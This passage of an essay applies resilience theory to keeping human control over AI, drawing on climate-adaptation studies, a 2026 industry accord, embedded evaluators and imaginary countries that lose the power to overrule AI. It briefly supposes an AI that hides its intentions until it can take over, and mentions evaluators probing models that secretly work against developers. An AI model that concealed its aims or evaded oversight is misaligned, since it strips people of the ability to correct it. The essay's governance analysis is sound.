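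Counting mentions would have been misleading. Risk thresholds had 25 matches, more than any other indicator. Yet Microsoft does not rule out releasing a model at its highest risk level, which includes models that could fully automate AI research, though such a model gets further review and safeguards. Simons and colleagues read the excerpts and found that the 15 matches for repairing harm mostly concerned fixing computer security, not helping people whom an agent had harmed. They suggest that later researchers could use AI to code the documents of hundreds of companies, but those researchers would have to check that the AI made the same distinction.

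No one has yet shown that companies with better scores cause less harm. Simons and colleagues propose comparing the scores with databases of AI incidents. This would be a valuable test, but a company that hides its failures will seem to have few of them, so researchers would need records from regulators, insurers or victims as well as from the companies.

### From capacity to action

Climate researchers have tried to measure adaptive capacity for much longer, with discouraging results. *Adaptive capacity to climate change* (Siders, 2019) reviewed 276 studies and found more than 64 sets of indicators, 37 substitute measures of success and 158 factors that might matter. Of these studies, 46% cited no earlier work on adaptive capacity. According to Advanced Science News' *Adapting to Climate Change Together* (2019), only one set of indicators appeared in more than one paper, and most researchers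 did not define adaptive capacity at all. Because indicators were so rarely reused, researchers could not learn which ones worked.

The early research also assumed that people with more money, education, infrastructure, natural resources and social ties were better able to adapt and would do so. Mortreux and Barnett (2017), in *Adaptive capacity*, point out that nobody had properly tested whether capacity turns into action, and they describe several cases in which it did not.

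In northern Burkina Faso, the Rimaaibe, a traditionally disadvantaged group, adapted better than the wealthier Fulbe. The Rimaaibe combined several ways of making a living, while the Fulbe valued living apart in the bush, which limited their options. In South India, the most vulnerable fishing households were richer ones that depended entirely on fishing, rather than the poorest.

Rich countries have the same problem. A review of over 300 examples of climate adaptation in the United Kingdom found that more than half were research activities. In Australia, Barnett and another colleague argued that governments favour research because it lets them put off hard decisions. The same could easily happen in AI governance, where a government that funds many studies of AI risk would seem to have a lot of capacity but might not have used any of it.

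Mortreux and Barnett think the theory works reasonably well for households but explains very little about countries. They criticise national indexes that rely on figures such as income per person and infant mortality, both of which Gandhi and colleagues use. *Adaptive capacity beyond the household* (2022) recommends matching indicators to the level at which policy might apply. For human control over AI, that level would often be a hospital or a benefits agency rather than a country.

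Beliefs may explain part of the gap between capacity and action. Among rice farmers in Sri Lanka, the best predictor of intending to adapt was believing that adapting would work. Older people in Britain agreed that heatwaves endanger the elderly but did not think of themselves as elderly, and few took precautions. Officials may similarly accept that other agencies depend too much on AI without thinking that their own does.

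Past experience has less consistent effects. Some studies find that people who have lived through a disaster prepare more, and others find they prepare less. People who have coped with minor cyclones may conclude that they can handle a major one and ignore the warnings. Managers at an agency that has come through several short AI outages could make the same mistake about a long one.

### One island in Papua New Guinea

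Much of this research relies on what people say they would do. Barnes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Social determinants of adaptive and transformative responses to climate change*, asked what people had done. They surveyed 138 of the 140 households on a low-lying island that was already losing land to the sea, and compared 20 indicators of capacity with each household's actions.

Building a sea wall or changing fishing methods counted as adaptation. Transformation meant a more fundamental change, such as planning for resettlement or taking up farming on an island where nearly everyone had lived off the sea.

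None of their measures of wealth, credit, money from relatives or flexibility in earning a living was significantly related to either kind of action. Many adaptation programmes try to increase these things. Money may still matter, since differences in wealth on one small island may be too slight to show its effect.

The behaviour of a household's contacts mattered more. Each additional contact who had adapted raised a household's odds of adapting by about 39%, and the figure for transformation was about 28%. Barnes and colleagues believe that households both copied their friends and chose friends who thought like them. The history of farming on the island suggests some copying. A conservation charity introduced farming in 2017, and it spread well beyond the people the charity had trained, many of whom never started or soon gave up.

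The most important result for measurement is that households that felt they had influence over fishing decisions had about 3.6 times the odds of adapting, but only about a third of the odds of transforming. Barnes and colleagues suggest that influential people resist fundamental change because they may lose from it. In a single score combining adaptation and transformation, these effects would partly cancel out, making influence seem to matter less than it does. This is a strong reason to keep transformative capacity separate from adaptive capacity in any framework for AI.

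The result needs repeating elsewhere. Barnes and colleagues counted a relationship as significant if there was less than a 10% chance of seeing one that strong by luck. Researchers more often use 5%. The link between power and more adaptation would pass either test, but the link between power and less transformation would narrowly miss the 5% one. With 20 indicators, about two would pass the 10% test by luck even if none of them mattered.

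### Adding up the indicators

Even good indicators are hard to combine. Walker and colleagues advise against measuring the aspects of resilience separately because a single aspect can mislead, as their example of a mammal's body temperature shows.

Averaging the indicators does not solve this. Suppose a country has to notice a cyberattack and respond in time to stop it. One country notices 90% of attacks but responds in time to only 10% of those, so it stops 9% of all attacks. Another notices 50% and responds in time to half of those, so it stops 25%. Both average 50%, so they would rank as equals on an index that gives every indicator equal weight, as Mortreux and Barnett report national indexes typically do.

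A drill avoids this problem because it tests all the steps together. If the benefits agency switches off its AI for a day, the share of claims that its staff still process depends on their skill, instructions and authority. One drill measures only how well the agency can cope. To measure adaptive capacity, the agency would have to repeat it. If staff process 60% of claims in the first drill and 75% in a similar one six months later, the agency has shown that it can find a weakness and correct it. If the result is 60% both times, its plans and budgets have not yet made a difference. Drills would not reveal everything, since staff could prepare for them, but they do measure whether the agency can act.

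### Capacities and traps

Adaptive capacity can also fade. Mortreux and Barnett cite evidence that people prepare more right after a disaster but return to their old habits within a few years. Laws can weaken too, as when the European Union postponed the AI Act's rule on human oversight. An index that gave credit for passing the Act in 2024 might not have reflected the delay.

In *Both adaptive and transformative capacities are necessary to navigate global polycrisis*, Søgaard Jørgensen, Delannoy and colleagues (2026) examined what could wear down capacity globally. A *polycrisis* is a set of crises, such as climate change, war and pandemics, that make one another worse. They attribute it to 14 "Anthropocene traps", harmful paths that societies get locked into, such as short-term thinking, social division, misinformation and growth for its own sake. They compared these traps with 23 capacities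 from earlier resilience research, 14 adaptive and nine transformative.

Ten of the traps threaten 18 of the capacities, including all nine transformative ones.

| | Adaptive capacities | Transformative capacities |
|---|---|---|
| Number under threat | 9 of 14 | 9 of 9 |
| Most common threats | Short-term thinking, losing touch with nature | Social division, growth for its own sake |
| Traps they mostly address | Those that come from the faster pace of change and from global connections | Those that come from technology and from growing social complexity |

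In about 70% of the threats, the trap can weaken the capacity and the capacity can also weaken the trap. Short-term thinking is involved in five of these cases. Politicians who look no further than the next election have little reason to fund institutions that plan decades ahead, but such institutions can make politics less short-sighted. If the two affect each other in this way, the order of events matters. A planning office founded early might limit short-term thinking, while one founded later might lose its budget before it could do so.

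Technological autonomy is the trap closest to losing control of AI, and only one of the 23 capacities addresses it. The lists of capacities date from 2003 and 2014 and come mainly from small and medium-sized case studies, so this suggests only that traditional resilience research offers little help with autonomous technology. Measures designed for AI, such as keeping staff who can work without it, are not on the lists and might still help.

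These figures reflect the researchers' judgments, not measured effects. Two of the researchers judged each of the 322 possible pairs of a trap and a capacity from written descriptions and recorded their reasons. A third reviewed the results, and they settled disagreements by discussion. One of the two had also led the work that defined the traps. The 70% is a share of the threats they identified, not the chance that a capacity will fail. They did not estimate how strongly any trap threatens a capacity, so a capacity threatened by one trap could be in more danger than one threatened by four.

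Søgaard Jørgensen and colleagues conclude that societies should develop adaptive and transformative capacities together, because the two mostly address different traps. They also think that adaptive capacities may protect transformative ones. Evidence from the households in Papua New Guinea suggests that developing both will be difficult. Feeling influential was associated with more adaptation but less transformation, so the people best placed to adapt an institution may also resist replacing it.

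## When do institutions have to be replaced rather than adjusted?

Replacing an institution usually takes more resources than adjusting it. Walker and colleagues think replacement may be necessary when a system has become untenable and people can hardly adjust it any further. The new system then depends on new variables, or on the old ones plus some new ones.

Suppose the benefits agency has lost nearly all its experienced caseworkers and has nobody left to train recruits. More money for hiring would not help. The government could instead replace the benefit with a flat payment to every adult, which a few clerks could run by hand. The system would then depend on an accurate population register rather than on experienced caseworkers. A flat payment would serve people with unusual needs badly, so few governments would choose it while the old system still worked.

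The agency could also have reached a flat payment by dropping one rule at a time, and nobody could have said which step turned an adjustment into a transformation. People will disagree about when a system is untenable, especially if they would lose from replacing it.

Folke, Carpenter and colleagues (2010), in *Resilience Thinking*, further blur the line between adaptability and transformability by defining transformability as the capacity to cross thresholds into new paths of development. By that definition, a manager who returns a turbid lake to its clear state by binding the phosphate might have transformed it, whereas Walker and colleagues call this adaptability. Walker and colleagues' definition is easier to apply because we can check whether the outcome now depends on something that did not matter before.

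### From cattle to wildlife

In southeastern Zimbabwe, many decades of cattle ranching had made the land worse for livestock, and the terms of trade had also declined. A severe drought in the early 1980s then triggered a transformation in which many separate ranches became a few wildlife conservancies. Their members removed all the livestock and fences and managed the land together for tourism and hunting.

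This case passes the test fairly clearly. Better grazing could not have fixed the terms of trade, and the new system depended on visitors as well as grass. Once the fences were gone, the scale of management also grew from a single ranch to a whole conservancy.

Walker and colleagues list Zimbabwe among the places where higher-level autocratic regimes later reversed local transformations. From 2000, President Robert Mugabe's government backed the seizure of commercial farms, and settlers occupied parts of the conservancies. The ranchers had changed how they used the land but not who owned it, and much of Zimbabwe's commercial farmland still belonged to a white minority, a legacy of colonial rule. The ranchers' new system therefore depended on a national dispute over land ownership that they could not settle.

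Kristianstad, a municipality in southern Sweden, has had more lasting success. Its wetlands include flooded meadows that need grazing and haymaking, and by the 1980s farmers were giving up both. Legal protection could prevent damage to the meadows but could not make anyone mow them. Sven-Erik Magnusson, who worked at the local museum, brought together farmers, bird experts and officials, and in 1989 the municipality set up a small organisation to coordinate them. It has no power to make rules. UNESCO recognised the area as a biosphere reserve in 2005. Walker and colleagues count Kristianstad among the local solutions that grew into regional transformations.

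Per Olsson, Carl Folke and Thomas Hahn studied Kristianstad and divided the change into three stages. While the old system is still running, people *prepare* by building up knowledge, contacts and an alternative. When an opening appears, they *navigate* the change. Then they *consolidate* the new system so that it can survive shocks. Magnusson spent years preparing, and his opening came when local politicians wanted a new image for the town. The Zimbabwean ranchers got through the drought but could not consolidate. The change in Kristianstad was also easier because nobody had to give up land or a livelihood.

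### Crises as openings

The *adaptive cycle*, the four-phase model behind panarchy, helps explain when openings appear. In a forest's growth phase, plants spread over open ground and newcomers can easily get established. In the conservation phase, large trees hold most of the light, water and nutrients, and the forest changes slowly and predictably but becomes less able to cope with shocks. In the release phase, a fire frees those resources in a short, chaotic collapse. During reorganisation, seedlings compete for the space, and the next forest may or may not resemble the last.

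Budgets, careers and contracts tie up an institution's resources. People defend these arrangements as long as the institution seems to work, but a crisis can free some of the resources. Folke and colleagues therefore describe crises as windows of opportunity for new ideas.

Managers can also delay transformation for too long. Walker and colleagues cite flood control and the suppression of forest fires at ever larger scales as examples of systems that became locked in and could not transform until it was too late. Fire suppression, for example, leaves more wood to burn in later fires.

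A crisis does not ensure that the replacement will be good. Walker and colleagues cite the economist Joseph Stiglitz, who compared good and bad outcomes after the fall of communism in Russia and the financial crisis in Southeast Asia, and attributed much of the difference to the order of reforms. People in a crisis have little time to work out that order.

People can start preparing for a transformation before they agree on where it should lead. In northern Wisconsin, local people and scientists imagined four futures for their lake district. In one, it became a theme park region, and in another, its population fell and tribal initiatives led the recovery. In a third, a growing population divided the lakes among different uses, and in the fourth, terrorism in Chicago drove people north and brought more government control. The scenarios received wide coverage in local media and started a lively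 debate. Walker and colleagues think the scenarios helped because people had found it hard to discuss change when so much was changing at once. They do not claim that the exercise made the region better at transforming itself.

They also speculate that transformability depends on varied skills, trust and a variety of institutions. Keeping these in reserve may conflict with making the present system as resilient as possible, since money spent on alternatives cannot be spent on defending it.

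### How law limits and enables change

*Transformative environmental governance* (Chaffin, Garmestani and colleagues, 2016) asks what a government would need to bring about a transformation deliberately. It defines *transformative governance* as the capacity to respond to, manage and even trigger regime shifts. Compared with ordinary adaptive governance, this requires more tolerance of risk, large investments, and changes in the economy and in who holds power. Those in charge rarely start a transformation, partly because it requires changing who holds power.

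Cosens, Ruhl and colleagues (2021) argue in *Governing complexity* that formal government and legal structures limit people's capacity to adapt. Public bodies, private groups and informal networks organise themselves to fill the gaps that states leave, as they did in Kristianstad, but Cosens and colleagues find that this is not happening fast enough. They want governments to help such arrangements emerge and to keep them legitimate, because otherwise unelected groups would be making public decisions. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Governing complexity* (2021), they also conclude that governments cannot manage complex change by designing programmes from the top down.

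Self-organised rules for AI probably need a legal minimum beneath them, because a company that ignores a voluntary limit can overtake the companies that respect it. In Kristianstad, by contrast, a farmer who refused to mow gained nothing at the other farmers' expense.

### What would count as a new variable for AI?

The companies that build the most advanced AI mostly decide what to train, whether it is safe and when to release it. Control depends largely on how good each company's safeguards are and how much pressure it faces from rivals. Better safeguards would be welcome, but they would be an adjustment. Three larger proposals could introduce a new variable, depending on how governments carried them out.

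| Proposal | New variable | When it would be more of the same |
|---|---|---|
| Verified limits on computing power | How much computing power inspectors allow a developer to use | Developers set their own limits, or nobody checks |
| Evaluators embedded in AI companies | Whether an outsider agrees that training or release may go ahead | Evaluators only give advice |
| An international authority | Whether countries admit inspectors and obey shared limits | Countries only exchange information |

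Limits on computing power have the advantage that inspectors can count chips. But a fixed limit would weaken as developers learned to do more with the same computing power, so someone would need the authority to keep lowering it.

Giving evaluators a veto would move the decision to outsiders but might not improve it. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very hard to know whether test results mean much outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that results become less reliable as testers move from single models to groups of agents. If nobody could proceed until a developer had shown its model to be safe, weak tests would at least lead to delay instead of false confidence.

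A mistake by a single international authority could affect the whole world. *Artificial intelligence, complexity, and systemic resilience in global governance* favours spreading decisions over many overlapping institutions because this makes governance more adaptable and robust. But developers might then move to wherever the rules are loosest. Countries could avoid both problems by agreeing on one limit and having several independent bodies check it.

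The best evidence that the present system is untenable comes from the companies' own employees, who wrote in July that no company could slow down alone. If competition limits how careful any company can be, improving each company's safeguards will not be enough. But governments have barely tried binding law. The European Union has only just gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, and New York's law has yet to take effect. So there is a strong case against relying on voluntary safeguards, but little evidence yet that ordinary regulation has failed.

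### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face and other organisations, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The companies promised to monitor their models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put a committee of independent board members in charge of the whole arrangement.

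Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the accord in court, although its measures could later become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and still decides what to do about the findings.

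The accord is an adjustment under the test for transformation because the same people still make the final decisions, although it could make a company better at detecting failures. An earlier attempt gives little reason to expect more. Four of the six companies were among the seven that made voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago* (2024) found better testing for flaws but no meaningful accountability, and one of its reviewers could not tell whether the companies would have made the same improvements without the commitments.

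The government has since added dates. On 3 December, the companies set the deadlines for auditors and minimum standards and said they would aim to have their board committees review compliance by the end of January, CNA reports. A deadline makes a broken promise easier to notice, but the White House announced no penalty. Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the force is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

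### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators came closer to being a new variable, at least as the companies first described them. In September, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same sort of access as its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that the two companies already run a joint business group and that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would partly address this objection.

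OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their terms appear in a critical account by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Organisation | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; public reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information |
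| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training by trial and error | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired called this a retreat from Altman's pledge. They may have a grievance, but the terms of the agreements support their claim. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. thezvi still welcomes the agreements as a first step. They usefully bar OpenAI from asking Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable, and they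 let Apollo tell readers how any removals affect its conclusions.

Neither company gave an evaluator the power to stop anything. Embedded evaluators could still help prepare for a transformation, because a future inspectorate would need people who know how these companies work.

### Washington and Beijing

A dialogue between the United States and China might seem a better candidate, since it adds a level above the companies and the national governments. In May 2026 China said that Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to start one (TAG24, *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*). The first exchange took place during trade talks in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month the two leaders agreed on an alert system for AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S.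 and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also quotes him on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. After the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement appeared in no written statement from the talks. Trump said both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards but had not defined them, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian account of his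 NBC interview.

By December, the dialogue had produced promises to share information and a spoken principle about weapons, but no limit that either country could check. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the American government also tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in the week of the meeting. The alert channel is probably the most useful result, because it could stop one country from mistaking an AI accident for an attack, and negotiators might later build on it. But it does not yet place any new condition on either country's AI development.

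### A crisis with no reorganisation

The ranchers in Zimbabwe could start again because they still had their land after the drought. Walker and colleagues stress that managers have to preserve critical resources through a collapse, since the next system develops from them. After an irreversible loss of control over AI, people would no longer have the authority to decide what replaced the old system. A society that waits for proof that its institutions are untenable might therefore get it too late to replace them.

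Smaller incidents may prompt the same institutional changes as a large crisis. Folke and colleagues argue that small-scale transformation supports resilience at a larger scale. The Hugging Face breach did no lasting damage to human control, and the accord followed less than twelve weeks after the attack began.

This only works if a survivable incident comes before an unrecoverable loss. If a survivable incident is ten times as likely in any given month, the chance that it comes first is about 91%. If the two are equally likely, the chance is 50%, and more capable AI could well push the odds in that direction. There may also be no minor incidents beforehand, as with an AI system that hid its intentions until it was strong enough to succeed.

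People can also draw the wrong lesson from small incidents, as they sometimes do from minor cyclones. If companies repair each fault but don't change how they make decisions, the repairs may work like fire suppression, preventing small failures without reducing the danger of a large one.

Governments can make better use of a small incident if they already have a plan. Suppose the risk of an unrecoverable loss is 3% a year. If governments need three years after an incident to design new institutions, the risk over that period is about 9%. If a plan is ready and takes six months to carry out, the risk is about 1.5%. For AI, such a plan might include a draft law, a register of advanced chips, trained inspectors and an agreement on what sort of incident would trigger the plan. Governments could do most of this without first agreeing that the present system is untenable.

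Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, makes a similar case about military AI. He told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or escalate a war, and that "we should do this homework before paying a terrible price". The Super Intelligence Force could start on such scenarios in its report, but Trump has said that the United States opposes any "globalist regulation" of AI, so the force is unlikely to propose binding international limits.

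## Can a society adapt in ways that give control away?

A society might never reach the crisis that makes it replace its institutions, because people can get used to losing control. They rely on AI a little more each year, expect less say over it, and still find their lives acceptable. This kind of adaptation is called *accommodation*, in which people change their habits and expectations to suit the AI systems and leave the systems as they are.

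Accommodation could easily pass for success. The argument runs as follows:

1. We judge a society's adaptive capacity by how well its services keep working as conditions change.
2. Handing decisions to AI can make services work better.
3. Handing decisions to AI can also leave people less able to correct, restrict or withdraw it.
4. So a society can seem to gain adaptive capacity while it loses control.

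The Danish colonoscopy trial showed that AI can improve a service. There is much less evidence that people lose skills permanently, but the argument only requires that this be possible. An agency that dismissed all its caseworkers would clearly find it harder to withdraw its AI.

The claim about how we judge adaptive capacity is easier to dispute. Walker and colleagues define adaptive capacity as people's ability to manage resilience, and uninterrupted service is at most a sign of that ability. In practice, though, people are limited to what they can measure. The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework, for example, gives credit for AI monitoring tools but does not account for dependence on them. The argument therefore counts more against the indexes than against the theory behind them.

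### Two countries with the same services

Two imaginary countries, Arden and Belmar, have the same population, income and AI systems. In both, AI schedules surgery, decides benefit claims and balances the power grid. Hospital waiting times are equal, and when a storm cut the power, both countries restored it within six hours. In Arden, officials can overrule the AI, and enough trained staff remain to run essential services without it for a while. Belmar has the same laws, but nobody there understands the systems well enough to change them, and its hospitals cannot open without AI.

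Suppose voters in both countries decide the AI gives too little weight to pain when it ranks patients waiting for surgery. Arden's health ministry changes the rule within a month. Belmar's parliament passes a resolution calling for the same change, but the ranking stays as it was.

Until that vote, nobody could have told the countries apart by their waiting times or power cuts. They recover from storms at the same speed (engineering resilience) and can survive storms of the same size (ecological resilience). The difference might stay hidden for a long time. If such a disagreement has a 5% chance of arising each year, there is a 36% chance that twenty years will pass without one.

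Real countries would probably not match so closely, because Arden has to pay for staff who practise working without AI. With equal budgets, its waiting times would be slightly longer, and a performance index would rank Belmar first.

If their AI nearly always does what they want, the people of Belmar may have lost very little comfort. But they are like tenants without a lease whose landlord has never raised the rent. Their situation is good only as long as the AI systems happen to do what they want, and they cannot do anything if that changes.

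An inspector could tell the countries apart by requiring a harmless change, such as switching which of two types of claim is processed first, and timing how long it takes. Passing this test would not prove that officials could reverse a decision the hospitals depend on, but failing it would be alarming.

The people of Belmar may not mind enough to ask for an inspection. In 2026, Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center asked 386 technology experts about life with AI. *Hundreds of global technology experts call for resilience infrastructure and radical change* (2026) reports that 56% expected more advanced AI to influence, guide or control most or nearly all human activities and decisions. Many wrote that most people would accept this passively and so would feel no need to be resilient. The experts were not a scientific sample, so the results reflect only the opinions of those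 who answered.

### Making control part of the definition

One reply is that if the power to overrule AI is part of a society's identity, then Belmar has collapsed rather than adapted, however well its hospitals run.

*Is resilience a normative concept?* (Thorén and Olsson, 2017) makes this reply precise by defining resilience as the ability of a system *S* to absorb a disturbance *D* while maintaining some property *I*, which stands for the system's identity. Its simplest example compares an egg with a tennis ball, where *I* is an unbroken shell and *D* is a squeeze. The ball is more resilient because its shell bends. Maintaining one property requires another to change, and Belmar gave up control so that its services could continue.

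Whether a country counts as resilient to more capable AI therefore depends on what we put in place of *I*.

| What has to stay the same (*I*) | Arden | Belmar |
|---|---|---|
| Services keep running | Resilient | Resilient |
| Services keep running and people can overrule the AI | Resilient | Collapsed |
| People make the decisions themselves | Collapsed | Collapsed |

The facts about the two countries are the same in every row. Even Arden fails if its identity requires people to decide each benefit claim, so anyone who includes control in the definition also has to specify how much.

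Brian Walker and David Salt's definition of resilience, which Thorén and Olsson quote, may already include some control. Under this definition, a resilient system keeps essentially the same function, structure and feedbacks. Belmar has lost one such feedback, in which voters complain about a waiting list and the ministry changes it. Accommodation is therefore a counterexample to measuring function alone, but not to resilience theory, at least in this version. Somebody must still decide which feedbacks matter, because the system only has to stay "essentially" the same.

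The Sámi, an indigenous people of northern Europe, show how much can depend on that decision. Thorén and Olsson write that Sámi resilience is low if being Sámi is mainly about herding reindeer, because outside economic interests have reduced access to grazing land. They write that it is high if being Sámi is mainly about language, because governments now recognise the Sámi languages and more people speak them. The Arctic Council's 2016 *Arctic Resilience Report* described several northern communities as resilient, including Kiruna, a Swedish mining town whose residents were willing to move because of the mine. Critics answered that the same responses could equally be signs of collapse and subordination.

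The Arctic Council's definition of resilience also included the ability to transform when necessary. Thorén and Olsson point out that herders could take this as advice to stop fighting for their land. Someone could give Belmar's voters similar advice. By the test in the previous section, Belmar may even have transformed itself, because its services now depend on a new variable, the reliability of its AI, instead of the skill of its officials. So transformability doesn't protect against losing control unless we also ask who can undo the transformation.

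With AI, the people who say what is central to a system will often have a stake in the answer. A company that sells AI to hospitals would probably say a hospital exists to treat patients. A doctors' union might add that doctors must make the diagnosis, and a health ministry might insist on its own authority over both. Thorén and Olsson think some such descriptions are more reasonable than others, but they deny that science can settle what is central to a society.

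Thomas Hahn, one of the researchers who studied Kristianstad, and his colleague Björn Nykvist offer a partial answer. They define adaptability as actors' capacity to avoid regime shifts they consider undesirable by changing how they manage an ecosystem. According to the Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Who's got the power?* (2017), they would drop words like "desirable" unless the writer names the actors or an explicit set of values. If this definition is applied to AI, Belmar's voters have very little adaptive capacity because they cannot change how their hospitals use AI, while the company that supplies the AI might have a great deal.

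Naming the actors does not settle who they should be. A country could decide that by public vote and let later votes change the decision. Preferring decisions that people can revise is also a value judgement, but people with very different values can accept it because any of them might lose the next vote.

### Is resilience a way of avoiding politics?

Many social scientists think resilience theory has deeper problems than careless definitions. In *Why resilience is unappealing to social science*, Olsson, Jerneck and colleagues (2015) show that social scientists use the theory less than ecologists do, and argue that several of its basic ideas, including system boundaries, self-organisation and function, cause friction between the natural and social sciences. A heart, for example, has a fairly clear function, but people disagree about what a welfare system is for, so a researcher who assigns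 it one function takes a side in that disagreement.

The geographers Muriel Cote and Andrea Nightingale argued in 2012 that dominant social values shape resilience as a framework. A study of a fishing village's resilience might therefore adopt the aims of whoever runs the village without noticing that others object. David Chandler, a political theorist, criticises resilience from the standpoint of liberal government, in which people can hold their rulers to standards fixed in advance. Supporters of resilience tend to distrust such standards because they think useful knowledge is always partial and depends on the situation. That view is sensible for managing a forest, but Belmar's voters need a fixed standard, or they will have no grounds to complain when the AI meets its promised waiting times and ignores their resolution.

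Mark Neocleous makes the strongest claim, that resilience serves state control and capitalism. *Resilience as the policing of critique* replies that this conclusion seems decided in advance, because resilience became influential without any particular group promoting it. The reply only partly succeeds, because an idea can suit powerful people even if they did nothing to spread it.

The most practical criticism concerns who has to adjust. *I base my life on sadness*, a study of young Haitians, reports growing criticism that talk of resilience holds individuals responsible for their suffering instead of the systems that cause it. It also cites the view that celebrating resilience among the poor is cruel if the promise of a better life is empty.

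The same could happen with AI. A government might retrain workers whom AI has replaced and teach pensioners to recognise fake voices on the telephone. Both measures could help people, but they leave the workers and pensioners to deal with decisions somebody else made. A government that does nothing more has accepted those decisions. Simons and colleagues found a similar gap at Microsoft, whose documents contained no clear promise to compensate people harmed by AI agents.

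The resilience researchers Hahn and Nykvist reviewed 183 papers to test the accusation that their field ignores power (*Are adaptations self-organized, autonomous, and harmonious?*, 2017). A third of the papers treated adaptability as something people pursue intentionally, often by building networks to change who holds power. The Stockholm Resilience Centre, where Hahn works, concluded that resilience research does not ignore power or conflict.

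Hahn and Nykvist refute the claim that the whole field ignores power, but they leave open whether most of it does. In 51% of the papers, adaptation was described as happening by itself, without people who had aims and strategies. Two thirds of the papers used adaptability as a term of approval or disapproval, whether openly or vaguely. In a larger set of 798 papers from 2001 to 2015, a quarter mentioned transformation in the title, abstract or keywords, but fewer than 6% mentioned power. Some papers surely discuss power without naming it in the abstract, so 6% underestimates how many consider it.

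The field also took a "social turn" in the decade before 2018, according to Stone-Jovicich, Goldstein and colleagues (2018) in *Expanding the contribution of the social sciences to social-ecological resilience research*. Their paper introduces a collection in which two papers deal mainly with power. It acknowledges that natural scientists have often given social scientists a service role, in which they may observe the research but not disturb it. Barnes and colleagues could link influence to less transformation in Papua New Guinea only because they had asked households about power.

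Giving up the idea of resilience because of these criticisms would be a mistake. *The Evolution of Resilience* observes that pessimistic criticism has not slowed the idea's spread and has only moved critics further from policy. The critics may still be right, but this is a reason to ask for specific improvements to the idea. For example, anyone proposing a measure to make a society more resilient to AI could be required to state who will have to change their behaviour, who chose the change those people are adjusting to, and whether they can refuse it.

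### When resilience is harmful

Thorén and Olsson observe that resilient democracy is good and resilient oppression is bad. They think courage is different because it can never be bad in itself, even if it leads someone into trouble. *The need for general adaptive capacity* accepts that its approach leaves out whether it is good to be resilient. A government deciding what to strengthen has to consider that question, even though a theory of complex systems does not.

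AI could make a bad regime more resilient. A government that uses AI to predict shortages and repair faults early will give its citizens fewer reasons to protest, whether or not they would choose that government. If it also needs fewer officials and soldiers, fewer people can refuse its orders, as accounts of gradual disempowerment describe. Such a government might have excellent control over its AI systems, so human control can be very resilient even when one person holds all of it.

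Belmar's arrangements could be hard to leave even without a tyrant or an AI system that resists the change. Suppose its people want Arden's arrangements instead. Training enough staff would take six years, and waiting lists would be 15% longer in the meantime because experienced people would be teaching instead of working. Belmar holds elections every four years, so any government that started the reform would face the voters while the lists were longer and before anyone saw a benefit. Each government might therefore sensibly leave the reform to the next, even though most voters would prefer the result.

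This is a reason to act before dependence sets in. Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, one of the experts in the Elon survey, defends outright prohibitions, arguing that some harms are "systemic and irreversible once entrenched" and that the people affected often have no realistic way to resist. A mistaken prohibition can also become entrenched, but repealing it is usually easier than rebuilding a profession.

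Governments could also make AI's authority expire. Opponents of a law that permanently lets AI decide benefit claims need a majority to end the arrangement, but if the law lapses after five years, its supporters need a majority to keep it. An expiry date only works if the agency could run without the AI by then. Otherwise legislators will renew the law every time, as they would in Belmar.

### Preserving control or changing together

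Everything so far assumes that people should keep the power to overrule AI. Some writers think this is the wrong aim because people and AI will change too much for any fixed arrangement to last.

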